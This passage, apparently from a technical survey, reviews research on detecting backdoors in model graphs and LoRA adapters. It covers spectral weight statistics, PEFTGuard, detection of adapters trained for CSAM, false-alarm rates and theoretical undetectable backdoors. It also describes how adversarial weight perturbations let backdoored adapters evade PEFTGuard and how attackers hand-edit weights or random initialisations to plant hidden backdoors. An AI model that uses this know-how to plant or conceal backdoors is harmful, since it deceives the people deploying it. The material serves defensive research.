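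5. It repeats this until the final outputs match, or else reports the earliest difference it can't explain.

Emerge showed that the two versions were equivalent for one model from each of five families, taking 11 seconds for the smallest and 350 seconds for one with 12 billion weights. It also found 10 of 13 known bugs, plus eight new problems that developers later confirmed.

Zhan and colleagues built Emerge to find mistakes, and a deliberate backdoor is harder to find. Emerge examines only the paths that its test inputs activate, and two of the three bugs it missed were in branches that those inputs never reached, as a backdoor would be by design. If Emerge could encode the added operations for its solver, the solver might find the trigger, since it searches for any input on which the original and tampered versions differ. If Emerge fell back on random inputs, it would almost certainly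 miss the trigger and might accept the tampered graph as equivalent. Nobody appears to have tested this. Emerge also has to run the models, so it isn't purely static, and Zhan and colleagues didn't test it on ONNX Runtime, the usual program for running ONNX files.

Another approach is to prove that each rewriting rule is safe. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) can automatically prove that a rule preserves the result for tensors of any size. If an optimizer used only proven rules, a defender could apply the same rules to the approved graph and expect to get the deployed one. An unexplained operation would then be much stronger evidence of tampering.

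A much coarser approach is to identify a model's family from recurring patterns in its graph. In *ShadowGenes*, Schulz and Evans (2025) tested a tool that does this on more than 1,400 labelled models. It recognised 97.5% of them on average, and 99.5% of its identifications were correct. Such a tool could expose a file whose name doesn't match the model it contains. But a ShadowLogic backdoor leaves the family's usual patterns in place, so the tool would probably identify the model correctly and miss the backdoor.

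### Proving that users' data stays separate

A defender without a trusted graph can sometimes prove that a particular kind of backdoor is absent. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack on batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together to save time. The attack adds a few operations to a model's graph that copy data between requests when one of them contains a trigger. In the office assistant, such a backdoor could let one employee receive or replace the answer to another's message.

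One checker gives each request in the batch its own label and follows the labels through every operation. If an operation combines data from two requests, its result carries both labels. The model passes only if each request's output carries that request's label alone. Disguising the added operations doesn't help the attacker, because the checker tracks where the data goes.

The team ran the checker on 1,680 ONNX files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 safe and found leaks in 269, all from an ordinary quantization operation that uses the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. These leaks are real, but accidental and probably hard to exploit. The checker reached neither verdict on the other 1,050 files. It needs a rule for every operation in the graph and fixed sizes for all the tensors, and many models don't meet those conditions.

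Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes to check, which is acceptable for a test that runs once before deployment. However, each proof covers only one set of input sizes. A backdoor could activate only at sizes the proof doesn't cover, so Küchler and colleagues advise checking every variant a firm deploys.

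## Detecting backdoored adapters from their weights

Suppose the IT department wants to add to the office assistant the translation adapter that an employee found online. The weights are in a valid safetensors file, the configuration names the right base model, and the rank and target modules are ordinary. The adapter could still contain a backdoor, and the department has no trusted copy to compare it with. Without running the model, the department can only inspect the numbers in the adapter's two thin matrices.

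Several research teams have built detectors that work from an adapter's weights, and two report perfect or nearly perfect results. A third found a statistic that detected backdoors perfectly on one base model but did little better than chance on a larger one.

### Why a backdoor might leave a trace

The simplest backdoor is a narrow rule: if the trigger is present, give a certain response. An adapter could carry out such a rule with a correction made of a single piece:

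ΔW = γwaᵀ

where a is the input pattern that the piece responds to, w is the output pattern that it adds and γ is its strength. For an input x, the correction adds γ(a·x)w to the output. The number a·x measures how much of the pattern a is in x. Without the trigger it is close to zero and the adapter adds almost nothing, and with the trigger the adapter pushes the output in the direction w.

Ordinary fine-tuning usually teaches many things at once, such as vocabulary, tone and layout, so it should spread its changes over more pieces. A backdoored adapter might therefore stand out by having one unusually strong piece in some of its matrices.

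This reasoning could fail. An adapter with a narrow but harmless task, such as only labeling film reviews as positive or negative, might look as concentrated as a backdoor. A backdoor can also be broad, like the one in Red Hat's laboratory adapter, which reacted to a topic. And a backdoored adapter still has to do its ordinary job, so the pieces that do that job may be stronger than the one that carries the backdoor.

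### Five measurements and a worked case

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe each correction with five measurements. Four of them use only its singular values, σ₁ to σᵣ, listed from largest to smallest:

- **Largest singular value**, σ₁.
- **Frobenius norm**, √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²), the overall size of the correction.
- **Energy share**, σ₁/(σ₁ + … + σᵣ), the strongest piece's share of the total.
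- **Spectral entropy**, −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pᵣ ln pᵣ), where pⱼ is the share of piece j. It is highest when all the pieces are equally strong and falls towards zero as one piece takes over.

Here are two corrections of rank 4 whose singular values have the same sum:

| Measurement | Singular values 4, 3, 2, 1 | Singular values 9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 4 | 9 |
| Frobenius norm | 5.48 | 9.02 |
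| Energy share | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Spectral entropy | 1.28 | 0.43 |

The shares in the first correction are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so its entropy is 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.28. Four equal shares would give the maximum, ln 4 = 1.39. In the second correction, one piece has 90% of the total and the entropy is 0.095 + 0.150 + 0.105 + 0.078 = 0.43. If backdoors concentrate an adapter's changes, backdoored adapters should look more like the second correction.

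The fifth measurement, **kurtosis**, uses the entries of the correction itself. It is the average fourth power of the entries' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. If half of 100 entries are 1 and the other half are −1, the kurtosis is 1. If one entry is 1, one is −1 and the other 98 are zero, it is 50. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. High kurtosis means a few entries are far larger in magnitude than the rest.

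The largest singular value and the Frobenius norm depend on the adapter's scaling constant, so a detector that uses them also needs the configuration file. The energy share, entropy and kurtosis don't depend on the constant.

### Twenty numbers from one layer

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested these measurements on adapters for the base models Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B. Each adapter had a rank of 16 and changed only the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) of the 21st layer. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Five measurements on each of four matrices give 20 numbers per adapter.

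For each base model, the team trained 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for calibration, plus 50 of each for testing. The clean calibration adapters came from eight datasets covering following instructions, reasoning, answering questions, writing code and classifying text. Half of the backdoored adapters had the meaningless trigger "cf" and half had the phrase "Important update:". The trigger appeared in 1%, 3% or 5% of their training examples.

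The detector uses logistic regression. It puts the 20 numbers on a common scale, multiplies each by a learned coefficient, adds them up and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The team fitted the coefficients on 80% of the calibration adapters and used the rest to set the threshold. The detector made no mistakes on the test adapters for any of the three models.

To see which measurements mattered, the team also tested each one alone on the calibration adapters. The table gives each measurement's AUC, averaged over the four matrices. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored adapter above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

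| Measurement | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Energy share | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

These figures slightly overstate how well the measurements separate the two groups, because the team counted whichever direction, higher or lower, worked better. Even so, the measurements of concentration and extreme entries clearly did better than the measurements of size, as expected if a backdoor is a narrow rule. The team fitted a separate detector for each model because no measurement was best on all three and the detector relied on different matrices in different models.

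The strongest piece sometimes revealed the planted response. In the Llama adapters, the team converted the direction that this piece adds to the output matrix into a ranked list of tokens and searched the top 20 for one related to "HACK", the backdoor's intended output. If they found none, they recorded a rank of 21. The average rank was 21.0 for clean adapters, 20.35 for backdoored adapters with 1% poisoned examples, 9.59 with 3% and 4.75 with 5%. A person could often have identified the response from the more heavily poisoned adapters but hardly ever from the lightly poisoned ones, which the detector still caught.

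The perfect score is limited evidence of how well the detector works. The test adapters were new, but they used the same two triggers the detector had learned from, so the test doesn't measure how well it would recognise a different one. The paper lists the clean adapters' tasks but only the triggers and poisoning rates of the backdoored ones, so a difference in ordinary training data between the two groups may have helped the detector. The test also included only fifty clean adapters, and a detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean adapters would still have about an 8% chance of passing all of them.

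The adapters were also unusually easy to inspect. Each one changed a single layer, so everything it had learned, including any backdoor, had to be in the four matrices that the detector read. The office assistant's adapter changes 128 matrices, and a backdoor could be in any of them. Separation also varied widely by layer. The team trained adapters in other layers and combined several measures of separation into a score from 0 to 1. The 21st layer scored 0.79 and the 9th only 0.07.

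### Learning from the whole correction

Five measurements discard nearly everything in a matrix. PEFTGuard, which Sun and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, works from the complete corrections:

1. It multiplies each pair of thin matrices to get the full correction. Adapters of different ranks then have the same shape.
2. It stacks the corrections from all the layers. For Llama-2-7B, the query and value matrices of 32 layers make 64 tables of 4096 by 4096, a little over a billion numbers.
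3. A small neural network shrinks the stack with a convolutional layer, which passes learned filters over the tables, and then classifies the adapter as clean or backdoored.

Replacing the learned filters with simple averaging cut accuracy from 98% to 50%, the same as guessing. The AUC was still 0.74, so some of the signal survived, but averaging over regions of the matrix clearly weakened it.

The team built 13,300 adapters to train and test PEFTGuard, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. Most combinations of base model, dataset, trigger and training method have 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters. The triggers include a rare word such as "cf", a fixed sentence, a particular sentence structure and text in the style of the Bible. The last two contain no fixed phrase for a defender to search for.

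When the training and test adapters came from the same combination, PEFTGuard was 98% to 100% accurate on every language model and trigger tested. On a text-generation task where PEFTGuard was 100% accurate, an earlier method that runs the suspect model on specially chosen inputs was 51% accurate. PEFTGuard was 97% accurate with only 100 training adapters and 100% accurate with 200.

Sun and colleagues then tested PEFTGuard on adapters unlike those it was trained on. Half of the adapters in each test were clean, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

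| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters of rank 256 | Other ranks from 8 to 2048 | 96% to 100% |
| Ordinary LoRA | Three close variants (QLoRA, LoRA+, DoRA) | 99% to 100% |
| Ordinary LoRA | AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training | 50% |
| One kind of trigger | Each of the other three | 50% to 64%, except one pair at 95% |
| Three kinds of trigger | The fourth | 90% to 95% |

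PEFTGuard's AUC on AdaLoRA adapters was 0, which means that it scored every backdoored adapter below every clean one. The weights of the two groups differed clearly, but in the opposite direction from the difference PEFTGuard had learned. When PEFTGuard was trained on AdaLoRA adapters instead, it detected the backdoored ones perfectly, even though their backdoors worked only 11% of the time, compared with 93% for ordinary LoRA. So PEFTGuard can apparently recognise traces of poisoned training data whether or not the backdoor works. That is useful to a defender, but a high detection rate doesn't prove that PEFTGuard has found the backdoor's mechanism.

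New triggers are the more serious problem, since an attacker can choose any trigger. PEFTGuard's accuracy on them was poor partly because its threshold was wrong for them. After training on the fixed-sentence trigger, for example, it was only 64% accurate on the Biblical-style trigger, but its AUC was 0.965, so it almost always scored a backdoored adapter above a clean one. A defender could use clean adapters alone to set a new threshold for a chosen false positive rate, though Sun and colleagues don't report how well that works. For other pairs of training and test triggers, the AUC was as low as 0.66, and moving the threshold would help much less.

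Training on more kinds of trigger helped most. The team trained three networks on three kinds, using a method that teaches a network to group similar adapters together, and averaged them. This raised accuracy on the fourth kind to between 90% and 95%. With only two kinds in training, the same method was 50% to 59% accurate on sentence-structure triggers, the hardest kind to recognise without examples. All of these tests used news-classification adapters for one base model, and the clean adapters were the same for every trigger, so the results give little information about false alarms on clean adapters for other tasks.

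A base model whose matrices have a different size needs a new classifier. To check the translation adapter, the department would have to train 100 or more adapters for its own base model, half of them backdoored. The host of a large repository could do this once for each popular base model, but it makes little sense for a firm with one adapter to check.

### Altering an adapter to evade PEFTGuard

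Sun and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about PEFTGuard and alters a backdoored adapter before uploading it. The attacker wants the adapter to pass as clean but still do its ordinary task, here classifying film reviews, and respond to the trigger. They tested random noise and four established methods (FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD and C&W) that calculate which small changes would most mislead a classifier. For those four, they assumed a strong attacker who can train a copy of PEFTGuard on the same adapters with the same settings.

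| Alteration | Backdoored adapters that PEFTGuard missed | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97% | 100% |
| Strong random noise | 0% | 65% | 79% |
| FGSM, stronger setting | 92% | 45% | 14% |
| I-FGSM, middle setting | 65% | 97% | 79% |
| I-FGSM, strongest setting | 100% | 97% | 46% |
| PGD, strongest setting | 100% | 83% | 41% |
| C&W, one of five settings | 87% | 97% | 57% |

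Random noise never evaded PEFTGuard, even when it was strong enough to ruin the adapter, but the calculated changes did. The team's conclusion that evading PEFTGuard significantly degrades the model is true of FGSM but too reassuring for I-FGSM and C&W. I-FGSM left the adapter's ordinary accuracy intact at every setting, and C&W did so at three of its five settings. At the strongest I-FGSM setting, every adapter evaded detection and the backdoor still worked 46% of the time on average.

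The 46% average has a standard deviation of 48 points, so the backdoor must have survived almost completely in some adapters and disappeared in others. An attacker can test the altered adapters before uploading any and publish one that still works. Sun and colleagues' strong attacker does need a good copy of the classifier, but the team has published its adapters, so a defender should probably train on different ones and keep them private.

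### A statistic that stops working on a larger model

Lelle studied adapters for the security filter that calls a message harmless if it cites an RFC. The adapters change seven matrices in each of 28 layers, 196 in all. Four of the seven are attention matrices, and the other three belong to the layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately.

Lelle divided the Frobenius norm of each matrix's correction by the square root of its number of entries, which gives the typical size of one entry. The statistic is the standard deviation of these 196 sizes. If four matrices had typical entry sizes of 2, 2, 3 and 3, the statistic would be 0.5. If a backdoor raised the last two to 4, it would be 1. The calculation takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

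On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the statistic perfectly separated 4 clean adapters from 30 backdoored ones, but the lowest backdoored value (1.062 × 10⁻⁴) was only about 1% above the highest clean value (1.052 × 10⁻⁴). Lelle had tried 19 statistics and this one did best, but the separation is unlikely to be luck, because a meaningless statistic would rank the four clean adapters lowest only once in 46,376 tries. However, the four clean adapters were all trained for the same task with the same settings, so they don't show how much clean adapters vary in general.

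Measurements of concentration did badly here. Lelle reports AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64 for most of them and calls the idea of a dominant singular direction "decisively rejected". That is slightly overstated, because the average spectral entropy of the feed-forward matrices had an AUC of 0.92 and was lower in the backdoored adapters, as the idea predicts. Even so, measurements of size clearly worked better.

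The extra size was mostly in the feed-forward block. Corrections to its three matrices were 1.9% to 2.9% larger in backdoored adapters, compared with 0.4% to 1.4% for the attention matrices. To test whether the block mattered, Lelle ran one backdoored adapter and replaced one matrix's outputs, a few layers at a time, with those from a clean adapter. On 30 test messages, the backdoor's success rate fell from 73% to 3% when Lelle replaced the outputs of the matrix that produces the feed-forward block's result. Replacing the attention value matrix's outputs never brought it below 47%. This experiment requires running the model and covers only one pair of adapters, but its result is consistent with the weight measurements.

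Lelle then repeated the weight test on other models and ranks:

| Base model | Rank | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 16 | 4 | 30 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 32 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 | 4 | 19 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 3 | 3 | 0.56 |

On the 7B model, the random seed affected the values more than poisoning did. The seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, determined the adapter's starting weights, the order of the training examples and which examples to poison in Lelle's experiments. Whether clean or backdoored, all the adapters trained with seed 1 had values from 5.73 to 6.00 × 10⁻⁵, and all those trained with seed 42 had values from 6.23 to 6.42 × 10⁻⁵. Poisoning shifted the average by about four times the clean adapters' standard deviation on the 1.5B model, but by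 about a quarter of it on the 7B model.

Adapters with 15 poisoned examples had backdoors that worked 96% of the time, yet their average value was the same as that of the clean adapters. The low AUC is therefore not due to the backdoored adapters, among the 19, that had so few poisoned examples that the backdoor rarely worked. None of the other statistics that Lelle tried on the 7B model had an AUC above 0.70 either. The best of them caught 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters without flagging a clean one.

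Lelle's threshold also fails when the rank changes. The threshold set on rank 16 adapters missed all three backdoored adapters of rank 8 and flagged all three clean adapters of rank 32, because corrections of higher rank are generally larger. A defender can read the rank from the configuration file and use a separate threshold for each rank, but needs clean adapters of the same rank to set each one.

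On the Llama model, a different statistic, the average size of the corrections, separated the two groups of adapters perfectly, as did three related statistics. With only three adapters in each group, however, a meaningless statistic has a one-in-ten chance of separating them perfectly in one direction or the other, so a few perfect scores among 19 candidates are not surprising. Lelle also treats this result as preliminary.

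### Why the results disagree

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that concentration was a good sign of a backdoor and size a poor one. Lelle found nearly the reverse. Nobody has run both detectors on the same adapters, but differences between the experiments could explain much of the disagreement.

| | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Lelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices the adapters change | 4 attention matrices in one layer | usually 2 attention matrices in every layer | 7 matrices in every layer |
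| Clean adapters per detector | 450, from eight tasks | usually 250, from one task | 3 or 4, from one task |
| What the detector reads | 20 numbers | the full corrections | one number |
| Test on unfamiliar triggers | no | yes | no |

The most important difference is probably the location of the backdoor. In Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' adapters, it could only be in the attention matrices of one layer. Lelle's adapters could also change the feed-forward blocks, and the backdoor used them. A detector that read only the attention matrices of the 21st layer would cover just 4 of the 196 matrices in Lelle's adapters, and the attention matrices changed least, so it would probably miss the backdoor.

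Adapters for eight different tasks probably vary a lot in size, which would hide a shift of 1% or 2%. Lelle's clean adapters were all trained on the same task with the same settings, so a tiny shift was visible except on the 7B model, where the seed had more influence.

Detection may also depend on the response the backdoor plants. A backdoor that makes a model write a word it would otherwise never use has to add a new output direction, which could show up as one strong piece. Lelle's backdoor only made the filter choose one of the two labels it already used, which may not need a new direction.

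Weights can hold evidence of backdoors even in large models, despite Lelle's 7B result. Sun and colleagues detected backdoors almost perfectly in adapters for base models with 7 to 13 billion weights. Their classifier learned from hundreds of adapters and could use any pattern in the corrections, whereas Lelle reduced each adapter to a single number. Lelle suggests measuring how far an adapter is from several clean ones trained with different seeds on the same base model, which might remove some of the seed's influence.

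Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' result is good evidence that a defender who has examples of an attack, and knows which layer to inspect, can recognise that attack in new adapters. Sun and colleagues' transfer tests are closer to a defender's usual situation, in which the trigger is unknown, but they support detection only after training on several kinds of attack. Lelle's experiment is the best evidence of how well a fixed rule works when the model, rank or seed changes. But Lelle set the thresholds on the same few clean adapters used to test the detector, so the reported zero false positives doesn't show how often it would wrongly flag new adapters.

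A stronger test would keep some triggers, tasks and seeds out of the calibration set and run all three detectors on the same adapters. Until someone runs that test, the department should treat a high score for the translation adapter as a reason to reject it or investigate further, but should not treat a low score as clearance.

### Identifying what an adapter was trained on

An adapter's weights can reveal its purpose as well as a backdoor. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) studied this for image generators in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*. Some people train adapters that make these generators produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Moderators can't check a suspect adapter by generating images, since the images may be illegal, and they can't rely on the uploader's description. Only 21% of the 63,288 image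 adapters the team examined on a large hosting platform came with detailed training records.

The team used harmless substitutes instead of training harmful adapters, mainly adapters trained on computer-generated faces of children, youths or adults. The team wanted to learn whether an adapter's weights reveal the age group of the faces in its training images, so that a detector trained on lawful material might later help find unlawful adapters.

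The method uses the same simple model of an adapter, γwaᵀ, where a is a cue in the input and w is the direction the adapter adds to the output. For each matrix, it takes the output direction of the strongest component and ignores that component's strength. For the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5, it joins the directions from 16 matrices into a list of 12,480 numbers and feeds them to a simple classifier.

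On 957 adapters covering seven kinds of subject, including faces, birds, scenes and textures, the AUC was 0.976. On the 300 face adapters, the AUC for distinguishing the three age groups was 0.993. When the team shuffled the labels as a check, the AUC dropped to 0.50. The classifier couldn't predict an adapter's rank, learning rate or training algorithm from the directions. This is an advantage over Lelle's statistic, which changes with the rank.

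Direction was more informative than size. In one comparison on the same seven subjects, the strongest output direction had an AUC of 0.979, compared with 0.959 for the singular values alone and 0.850 for the Frobenius norms alone. Using the three strongest directions raised the AUC only to 0.985.

Part of the signal comes from the source of the training images. A bird detector had an AUC of 0.957 when trained on two collections of bird photographs, but only 0.77 or 0.85 when trained on one and tested on the other, depending on which was used for training. The subject can therefore be detected from the weights, but less clearly than the main results suggest, because most subjects in the main test came from a single collection.

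A moderator also needs a detector that doesn't flag unrelated adapters. Africa and colleagues applied the age detector to 627 adapters trained on subjects such as birds and textures. It gave roughly equal probabilities to the three age groups and never assigned more than 70% to any of them. Adding noise to the weights, rescaling them or rounding them to 4 bits barely changed the detector's results on face adapters. The team found two other moderately effective ways to evade the detector but withheld the details.

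Hiding the subject behind a trigger made it harder to detect, but not impossible. The team trained 60 adapters to show one age group only when the prompt contained a rare phrase. The AUC for the age group was 0.83, compared with 1.00 for 60 adapters that had learned it openly. Chance for AUC is 0.5, not the 0.33 the team uses, which is chance for accuracy with three groups. The children's group was still the easiest to identify, at 0.96, while the youth group fell to 0.68.

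These results make it plausible that the method would work on harmful adapters, but the team has not tested it on any. Each adapter in the experiments had one main subject, while real adapters may combine several. Each base model also needed its own detector.

A similar method might show whether the office assistant's downloaded adapter was really trained on translation. But Africa and colleagues worked only with image models, and a language adapter's purpose may be harder to capture in one direction per matrix. Even if the method correctly identified translation, the adapter could still contain a backdoor, because it could have been trained on something else as well.

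## False alarms, adaptive attackers and backdoors that cannot be detected

Suppose the detector that scored perfectly in Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' tests flags the translation adapter. The weight the IT department should give the flag depends on how often the detector flags clean adapters and how rare backdoored ones are. Published tests give only a loose upper limit on the false positive rate, and nobody knows how many backdoored adapters are in circulation.

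### What a perfect test score is worth

For each base model, the detector flagged none of 50 clean test adapters. If its actual false positive rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)⁵⁰, which is 5% when p is about 5.8%. At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only false positive rates above about 5.8%.

Suppose a hub hosts 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are backdoored. At a false-alarm rate of 5.8%, the detector wrongly flags about 5,800 clean adapters. Even if it also catches every backdoored one, only 100 of its roughly 5,900 flags are correct, or one in 59. The table repeats the calculation for lower false-alarm rates. For each rate, it also gives the number of clean adapters the detector would have to test without a false alarm to rule out a higher rate.

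| False positive rate | False alarms on the hub | Flags that are right, at best | Clean adapters needed in a flawless test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 5,800 | 1.7% | 50 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 9% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 91% | 30,000 |

Someone then has to review the flagged adapters without knowing what trigger to look for. At half an hour each, 5,900 reviews would take one person about a year and a half. A second test that wrongly flagged 1% of clean adapters would cut the 5,800 false alarms to 58 if its errors were independent of the detector's. Two statistics computed from the same weights probably share many errors, so the second test should run the adapter in isolation.

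At the same rate, a firm with ten adapters has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm and should expect 0.6 on average. If its adapters are as rarely backdoored as the hub's, a flag is still wrong 58 times out of 59. But each flag takes only one review, a small burden compared with the harm from an assistant that leaks e-mail. The firm can also reject the translation adapter and look for another, whereas a hub that rejected every flagged adapter would turn away thousands of honest uploaders.

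The firm also knows more than the hub about where an adapter came from. If an adapter appeared on the server overnight and the department thinks there is a 10% chance that it is backdoored, a flag raises that to about 66%. If the department trained the adapter itself on data it trusts, a flag should barely change its estimate.

### Adapters unlike the ones in the test

The 5.8% limit applies only to adapters similar to the test adapters. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, measured how well detectors work on unfamiliar attacks. They used Sun and colleagues' public collection of adapters, trained each detector on three kinds of trigger and tested it on a fourth. Averaged over the four choices of test trigger, their own detector had an AUC of 0.94, PEFTGuard had 0.84, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' method had 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

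That comparison disadvantages the older detectors. Pitzalis and colleagues describe a version of Puertolas Merenciano's method that reduces an adapter to five numbers, whereas the detector with the perfect score used twenty. Those twenty come from four attention matrices, and the collection contains only two of them. PEFTGuard was limited to 24 hours of training, enough for almost three passes through the data. The 0.47 is therefore good evidence that a very short summary of one layer doesn't generalize to other people's adapters, but it isn't a fair score for the published detector.

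Z-PEFT also uses singular values, but it takes 16 measurements from each attention head (one of the parallel blocks into which a layer divides its attention matrices) in every layer. Its results were uneven, with an AUC of 0.64 on one unfamiliar attack and 0.26 on AdaLoRA adapters, which were not in its training data. An AUC of 0.26 means it tended to rank clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones, as PEFTGuard had. Its reported accuracy also depends on a threshold that Pitzalis and colleagues set using the number of backdoored adapters in the test. A hub doesn't have that number, so Z-PEFT's false positive rate in practice remains unmeasured.

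### Attackers who know the detector

Most of these results assume an attacker who makes no effort to avoid detection. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues state this assumption. They expect that an attacker who knew their measurements could try to spread the malicious change over more matrices or more singular values, but that this would weaken the backdoor. They tested neither expectation. Pitzalis and colleagues also leave open what would happen if an attacker imitated the statistics of clean adapters. Such attempts would take little effort, because anyone can run a published detector on an adapter before uploading it.

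Sun and colleagues found that small calculated changes could hide some adapters from PEFTGuard without destroying the backdoor. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a later attack, CBA, made PEFTGuard ineffective by combining weights so that the backdoor's signal was hard to separate from the rest. It concludes that detectors based on fixed parameters are fundamentally limited against sophisticated manipulation of weights. Neither 2026 team studying detectors based on singular values measured how much detection falls when the attacker adapts, or how much of the backdoor survives. Their error rates are therefore evidence about attackers who don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. Such attackers are probably common, and catching them is still useful.

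### Weights edited by hand

Nearly all the backdoored adapters in these tests were made by training on poisoned examples, so the detectors learned the traces that such training leaves. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) showed that an attacker can skip training and edit the weights of a finished model directly. Across four image datasets and four network designs, these backdoors worked at least 96% of the time and reduced ordinary accuracy by about 3%.

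Image networks have plenty of spare capacity for such edits. Hong and colleagues found that they could alter about 90% of a network's filters, one at a time, and lose less than 5% in accuracy. They also kept every edited weight below the largest existing weight in its layer, so a search for outliers would not reveal the edits. Many existing defences failed, and Hong and colleagues attribute this to an unstated assumption that backdoors come from poisoning.

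They argue that no complete defence is possible, because an attacker who knows the defence can edit the model to evade it, and they compare the problem to finding every malicious fragment in a compiled program. This is an argument by analogy, and their experiments covered only image classifiers much smaller than today's language models. But Tanveer put a backdoor in Phi-2 by editing the model directly, which suggests that the approach also works on language models.

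### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

An attack that beats today's detectors may still fail against a better one. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a backdoor could defeat every possible detector. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it find a tiny change to any application, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount, that turns a refusal into an approval.

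A backdoor is formally undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from one produced honestly by the normal training procedure. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. In the weaker form of this definition, the detector can only send inputs to the model and read the answers (black-box access), while in the stronger form it has all the weights and the training data (white-box access).

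The black-box result covers any model. The company adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, and changes the answer if it does. Without the key, finding a single input on which the altered and original models differ would be as hard as forging a signature, so behavioural testing does not help. Static analysis does, because the signature check is explicit in the weights and easy to find by inspection, as *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) notes.

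The white-box result is much stronger but covers only two simple kinds of model: random Fourier feature models and networks with one hidden layer of random weights. In both, the first layer is filled with random numbers, and training adjusts only what comes after it. The company trains honestly on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

In the network with a hidden layer, each row of the first layer should consist of d independent draws from a bell curve. The company instead draws rows that vary slightly more in one secret direction v, replacing the covariance matrix I with I + θvvᵀ, where θ is the strength of the extra variation. Moving an input along v then changes the hidden layer enough to change the answer. The direction involves only a few of the d inputs, and finding it is a problem called sparse PCA. If d is 4,096 and v uses 64 inputs, there are about 10¹⁴² sets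 of inputs to consider. The proof assumes that no method can avoid this kind of search when θ is small. The proof for random Fourier features instead assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. A fast algorithm for either problem would remove the corresponding guarantee.

This theorem does not show that ordinary poisoned adapters are undetectable. The company can hide its change because the honest weights are random numbers from a known distribution, whereas the matrices in a finished adapter are produced by training. An attacker who poisons training data also has far less control over the final weights than one who chooses them. Goldwasser and colleagues write that poisoning would probably be detectable, because known methods pick up the statistical traces it leaves. The theorem also concerns a detector that has no trusted copy of the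 particular model. If the bank had one, it could find the change by comparing hashes.

### Extensions to larger models

Three papers in 2026 moved the theory closer to the networks people use, though none covers language models.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in the final layers of trained image classifiers. On one standard dataset, the backdoors worked more than 93% of the time and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The attack also adds random noise to the weights it edits. The team proved, again assuming that sparse PCA is hard, that no efficient detector can tell the backdoored model from a clean model with the same kind of noise. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce that noisy model. Choudhary and colleagues had already argued that the noisy model gives the same answers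 as the original, so flagging it would be a false alarm. That argument holds for a detector that may flag only backdoors, but a cautious firm could reject any model with unexplained noise in its weights, if it can recognise the noise.

Eggen and colleagues' backdoor strengthens one of the directions that an image classifier has already learned to use to tell two classes apart. They only conjecture that it is undetectable, because nobody knows the true distribution of trained weights. They also assume that the defender has no clean version of the model.

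*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a backdoor can be hidden even from a detector with unlimited computing power, apart from a small error that shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more. The network can be deep, but its first layer must be a frozen random matrix, its later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and its inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The proof doesn't cover language models, because they start with a trained table of tokens. Unlike the backdoor in the bank example, this one lets the key holder change an input greatly while the output hardly changes. Bogdanov and colleagues also criticize the 2022 construction based on lattice problems, because someone without the key can manipulate the model at least as effectively as the key holder, so the hidden backdoor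 gives its owner no advantage.

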